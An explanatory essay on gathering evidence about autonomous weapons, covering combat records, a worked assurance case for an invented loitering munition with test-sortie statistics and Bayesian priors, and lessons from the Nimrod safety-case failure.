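The cause of the US strike on the school in Minab in February 2026 is still disputed. Bloomberg attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault. Bloomberg's account concerns software that people used to plan strikes, and does not report that a weapon selected the school autonomously.

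Even if that account is true, it does not establish how much the AI mattered. The software may have marked the school because someone gave it old images, and a human analyst using them might have made the same mistake. The images may instead have contained clear signs of a school that the software missed and a rested analyst would have noticed. Or the software may have given a suitable warning that the staff ignored.

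Investigators could test these explanations if they had the original inputs. They could run the same software with newer images, give the original images to analysts who did not know the outcome, and check what the staff looked at on their screens and for how long. Without those records, they would have to rely on the memories of people who may face blame.

### What a combat record needs

Armies can turn combat into much better evidence if they decide what to record before they use a weapon.

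| Record | What it should include | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | Time, place, orders, software version, and flights that crashed or found nothing | Testers have no reliable denominator |
| Sensor data | What the cameras and other sensors detected, including objects the software ignored | Nobody can replay the decision |
| The decision | The object selected, its score, the alternatives, and anything the operator did | Testers cannot separate a recognition error from a steering error |
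| Independent confirmation | What the weapon hit and who was there, from a source other than the weapon | The weapon marks its own work |
| Attacks withheld | Possible targets that the weapon or operator rejected, and why | A careful weapon looks the same as one that met no civilians |

Attacks that a drone withholds are evidence of whether it spares civilians, though armies may be tempted to leave them out of its record because nothing exploded. Suppose two drones of different designs have each made 20 attacks without hitting a civilian. One searched empty fields, and the other passed 2,000 civilian vehicles and attacked none. If those encounters were independent, the second drone's record would show with 95% confidence that it attacks fewer than about 0.15% of such vehicles. The first drone's record would show nothing about how it treats civilians, because it never encountered any.

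An army does not have to confirm every strike, which would be slow and sometimes dangerous. If it picks 300 attacks at random from 1,000, investigates each one properly and finds no civilians or civilian objects among the targets, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the attacks were wrongful. The sample must be random because investigators who visit only places that their own side later captures will miss cities deep in enemy territory, where the drones may behave differently. Investigators also need evidence from other sources, such as a second drone, hospital records and witnesses, because the attacking drone's video may show only what misled it.

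Data stored aboard the weapon are the hardest to save because the explosion usually destroys them. A drone can send its data back before impact, but only if it has a radio and the enemy is not jamming it. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so their operators probably received no direct record of what the software selected. An army that uses such drones could fly some of them without warheads and recover their computers, or send a separate aircraft to watch the attacks.

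Ukrainian experts could examine the Russian software because it was unencrypted, and most armies will try to encrypt theirs. Encryption stops an enemy from learning how to fool a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the weapon was programmed to attack. An army could keep encrypted logs and give the keys to investigators independent of both the unit that launched the drone and the company that made it.

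## A worked assurance case for a loitering munition

No single kind of evidence can justify fielding an autonomous weapon, because range trials, simulations and combat records are each incomplete. Engineers can combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that the Pentagon's guidebook recommends.

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this weapon rarely attacks the wrong target", and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Evidence from 2,995 successful trials, for example, supports a claim about using the weapon in villages only if the argument shows that the trials resembled village conditions. A finding that every trial took place in a desert would defeat that argument. Engineers call such findings "defeaters", and *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage them.

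### Safety cases in industry and defence

Britain formally introduced safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil companies had to produce them after explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator, who knows the system best, has to argue that it is safe rather than only follow a regulator's rules.

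The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* contrasts safety cases in civil and military aviation. For an airliner, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a safety case for their own part of the system. This works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so the operator keeps one case for the whole system. A munition that chooses its own targets needs a single case for the same reason.

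In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues proposed a way to build assurance cases for the US Department of Defense, where most of them worked. The top claim is that a system used within its defined scope will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers first define more specific claims and plan how to support them, then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at intervals and after major changes. The framework contains no pass marks, so developers still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

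The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers start with the dangers of the whole system and turn them into measurable requirements. For example, "identify pedestrians at a crossing" becomes a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% too large in any direction. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency brake. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so a weapon's case also needs evidence about its navigation, its warhead and the soldiers who launch it.

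### The munition and the claim

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. The one described here is invented, as are its test results. An infantry battalion launches it to search a square of countryside, five kilometres on each side, for armoured vehicles. It searches for up to 20 minutes and attacks the first vehicle its software identifies as armoured, without a person approving the target. If it finds none, it disarms itself and lands.

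The top claim is that the munition makes fewer than one unintended engagement per 1,000 sorties, under these conditions:

- daylight, without snow or fog
- farmland and villages, but no towns
- about 20 civilian vehicles in the search area on average
- only the kinds of armoured vehicle and decoy used in the tests
- one named version of the software.

Someone has to justify the figure of one in 1,000. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on an existing system, an established standard or the views of experts and users. Under *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British rules on military AI, developers who replace an existing method must consider whether its performance targets are still acceptable. The battalion could therefore start from the error rate of its piloted drones, if it knows that rate. Over 2,000 sorties a year, a munition at the limit would make two unintended engagements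 on average. Before the trials begin, the army should decide whether it can accept that number.

With 20 civilian vehicles in each search area, the limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 sorties is about one per 20,000 vehicles. The trials therefore need as many civilian vehicles in each search area.

The case rests on five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
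| The munition rarely selects the wrong object | Simulated sorties in ten environments | The scenes may not resemble war |
| The simulator is realistic | Live flights with results predicted in advance | The flights may miss rare failures |
| The munition stays within its area and time | Attempts to push it past both limits | An enemy may fake navigation signals |
| Soldiers launch it only in the stated conditions | Tests with ordinary crews | Crews may take more risks under fire |
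| Conditions have not changed since the tests | Records from use | Nobody may check what it hit |

### What one failure costs

By the zero-failure formula, the testers need 2,995 sorties without an unintended engagement to support the top claim at 95% confidence. That is about 1,000 hours of flying. If they allow one failure, they must find the number of sorties n at which a munition that fails exactly once in 1,000 would have no more than a 5% chance of failing once or not at all:

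0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The answer is about 4,740 sorties, so a single failure increases the number required by more than half.

| Failures allowed | Sorties needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The stricter plan also rejects more good weapons. A munition that fails once in 5,000 sorties, one-fifth of the failure rate the claim allows, would pass the first plan 55% of the time and the second 75% of the time.

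Testers must choose a plan before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 sorties, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 4,740. A munition whose failure rate is right at the limit now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. A pass therefore supports the claim at about 92% confidence instead of 95%.

The munition also has to work in different environments. Suppose the testers divide its operational profile into ten environments, such as open fields, woodland edges, and villages at harvest time, and fly about 300 sorties in each. If none fails, the evidence supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 across all ten environments combined, but only below about one in 100 for any single environment.

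This matters because a unit's risk depends on where it fights. Suppose the munition causes an unintended engagement in 0.5% of sorties around villages and never anywhere else. If villages account for a tenth of all sorties, the overall rate is one in 2,000 and the top claim is true. But a company that fights only around villages would see an average of one unintended engagement in every 200 sorties. The testers would have a 22% chance of flying all 300 village sorties without seeing one.

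### Checking the simulator

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each of the ten environments would take 2,995 failure-free sorties per environment, or 29,950 in all. That is far too many to fly, so the testers simulate most of them. Even a munition that fails once in 10,000 sorties would have only a 5% chance of completing all 29,950 without a failure. Because simulated sorties are cheap, the testers instead run 6,300 in each environment and allow up to two failures in each, which gives the same munition a 77% chance of passing in all ten.

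These 63,000 sorties are useful only if the simulator is realistic. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that it is, and note that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly. The testers fly 300 live sorties without warheads, 30 in each environment, over real vehicles and actors. Before each flight, they record the simulator's prediction.

The testers would learn very little from comparing the number of unintended engagements in the simulator and in real flights, because 300 flights will probably produce none whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. They need to compare near misses, which are more common. The munition attacks only if the classifier detects an armoured vehicle in most of a series of video frames, and a near miss occurs when it mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one in just a few of them. If the simulator predicts near misses in 4% of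 flights, the testers should see about 12 in 300. If they see 36, the simulator is making the classifier look much better than it is.

A good match on near misses makes the simulator more believable but doesn't prove that it predicts the rare failures. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Pentagon's operational test office, found that the basic methods for checking simulations are fairly well understood. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is still difficult to handle. If nobody thought to include a combine harvester whose long unloading pipe looks like a gun, more simulated sorties will not reveal the mistake.

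### Limits and operators

A separate monitor, like the one on the X-62A, ends the attack if the munition leaves its area or its 20 minutes run out. Such limits on place and time help to quantify the risk, as JSP 936 recognises. They also reduce what testers have to cover, because fewer things can happen in 25 square kilometres in 20 minutes than in a province in a day.

The monitor has to allow for its own errors. If jamming can shift the munition's estimated position by 200 metres, the programmed boundary must lie 200 metres inside the real one, which shrinks the search area from 25 square kilometres to about 21. The testers should also feed the monitor false positions and a wrong clock, because these faults are the most likely to defeat it.

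The operators can undermine the case even if the munition works perfectly within its limits. Suppose it makes 0.5 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties in the stated conditions and 20 per 1,000 outside them. If soldiers launch it outside those conditions in 3% of sorties, the overall rate is:

0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 20 ≈ 1.1 per 1,000

The top claim would still be true, because it covers only the stated conditions, but the battalion would exceed the rate its commanders had accepted. The testers therefore give ordinary soldiers missions that include some they should refuse, such as a search beside a market or over a road full of refugees. The testers count both the wrongful launches and the proper missions that soldiers refuse. JSP 936 calls for training on unusual situations so that users learn when to trust a system.

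### Monitoring after fielding

Once troops have the munition, the army compares the conditions of each sortie with those in the assurance case and independently checks a random sample of attacks. It should decide in advance what results would make it suspend the munition. If the true rate is one unintended engagement per 1,000 sorties, the chance of three or more in the first 500 is about 1.4%, so three would be strong evidence that the claim is false. The army should suspend the munition after a single unintended engagement if it cannot explain why it happened.

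Use could also begin with a few sorties in the easiest conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer expands use in stages as failure-free operation accumulates. For a weapon, even the first stage may put civilians at risk, so staged use should follow the range tests, not replace them.

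### Counting earlier evidence

The testers may already know a lot about the munition, because its maker has flown it and an earlier model may have used similar software. Bayesian methods let them use this evidence. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as test results come in. This gives them the probability that the munition meets the claim, which an ordinary confidence level does not provide. Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian approaches for combining contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational tests.

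Choosing the prior is difficult, and when testers see few or no failures, the conclusion is "seriously sensitive" to that choice, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference. Testers state only what they can justify, for instance that they are 80% sure the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. They then use the least favourable prior that fits that statement.

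For the munition, the least favourable prior puts the remaining 20% just above one in 1,000. There, the munition breaks the claim, but the trials are least likely to expose it. If θ is the starting probability that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, then after n failure-free sorties the probability that the claim is true is at least:

θ × 0.9999ⁿ / [θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ]

The table shows how many sorties bring this probability to 95%.

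| How sure the testers are at the start | Failure-free sorties needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Testers who are 80% sure can save more than a thousand sorties. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could also make it feasible to test driverless cars. But testers who are only 50% sure need more sorties than the ordinary formula requires. Those who begin 95% sure don't have to test at all, so even a conservative method cannot correct a starting figure that is too optimistic.

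Suppose the maker persuades the testers to start at 90% because an earlier munition had an excellent record, but the new one has a different camera. The testers then fly only 830 sorties. If the new munition fails once in 500 sorties, twice the permitted rate, it has a 19% chance of passing, compared with about 0.25% if they had flown 2,995.

The prior should therefore come from recorded evidence, and someone other than the maker should set it. The testers must also avoid counting evidence twice, so if 500 of the maker's flights helped to justify the 90%, those flights cannot also count towards the 830. Repeated flights over the same scene are also not fully independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to this problem by having assessors state how sure they are that one failure makes the next more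 or less likely.

### What would defeat the case

The army should write down the defeating findings before the trials, while nobody yet has a result to protect.

| Finding | Why the case fails | What the army should do |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongful attack with no known cause | The same fault may be common somewhere the trials barely covered | Suspend the munition until investigators find the cause |
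| Live flights go worse than predicted | The simulated sorties lose most of their value | Correct the simulator and check it against new flights |
| A new decoy fools the munition | The trials did not include it | Restrict use and test against the decoy |
| Developers retrain the software | The tested classifier is no longer in use | Test both old and new behaviour |
| Troops use it in snow, at night or over a town | The claim never covered those conditions | Stop, or build a case for them |

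An unexplained failure is more serious than its effect on the sortie count suggests. The testers' plan allows two failures in each environment, so the munition could attack an ambulance once and still pass. If investigators trace the attack to a cracked lens, engineers can inspect every lens and show that the correction works, though the failure must stay in the count. If nobody can explain the attack, the munition might attack every ambulance it sees from a certain angle. The reliability figure would then depend on how often the trials happened to include that angle.

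Enemies will use a decoy more often once they learn that it works. If they put plywood turrets on farm trailers throughout the search area, perhaps beside houses, the old failure rate no longer applies. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) makes a related point about longer wars, in which changing conditions and even new uniforms make a classifier less accurate. Its conclusion that nobody can reliably control such weapons is too sweeping for a narrowly limited munition that the army can withdraw, but the army has to notice the change in time.

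Retraining can also damage the software's existing abilities. A classifier that learns to ignore plywood turrets may start to miss real ones or mistake water tankers for tanks. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update. Earlier trials can inform the prior for the new version only if the testers have good reason to think the update did not make the software worse.

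### Cases written to persuade

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe and have little reason to look for contrary evidence. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, completed by 2005, should have revealed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists the safety case's errors. The case listed a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft, where none existed. It stated that the pipe was hot only while the engines were starting, though crews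 used it throughout flights. It also gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the aircraft on operations were having about one leak a fortnight.

Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, which was an optimistic prior that nobody had quantified. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and described many safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. Crews and maintenance staff could have corrected several of the errors in the Nimrod safety case, but operators at the aircraft's home base did not know it existed.

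Feakins and colleagues worry that developers of advanced AI will repeat the mistake by writing a case only when a system is ready for release. Such a case may show little more than that the developer looked for problems and found none. They point out that engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its design, and do not rely only on it not crashing in tests. The munition's team should therefore start the case before it chooses a camera, when a serious doubt can still change the design.

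Independent reviewers can challenge a biased argument, as defenders of assurance cases reply, and the Military Aviation Authority agrees that the system depends on someone doing this. But the Nimrod's case also had independent scrutiny, and the reviewers failed to stop it even though it left 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was true. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a public statement, welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

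Independent review is still not guaranteed. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, lists an independent safety auditor among the committee's members only "if appointed". The American framework leaves developers to set the rules for reviewing and accepting a case, so a programme could follow the framework and still choose sympathetic reviewers.

The munition's reviewers should not work for its maker or for the officer responsible for delivering it on time. They should write their own list of defeaters before reading the case, add scenes the developers have never seen, and have access to the raw recordings. They also need the authority to withhold approval.

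The reviewers should write their own scoring program and run it on all 63,000 simulated sorties, because spot checks would not be enough. If they rescored a random 300 sorties and found no mistakes, nearly 1% of the total could still have the wrong score. Hundreds of unintended engagements could then go unnoticed, while the plan allows at most 20. For the 300 live flights, the reviewers can watch the recording of every attack and check that the flights without an attack passed over civilian traffic.
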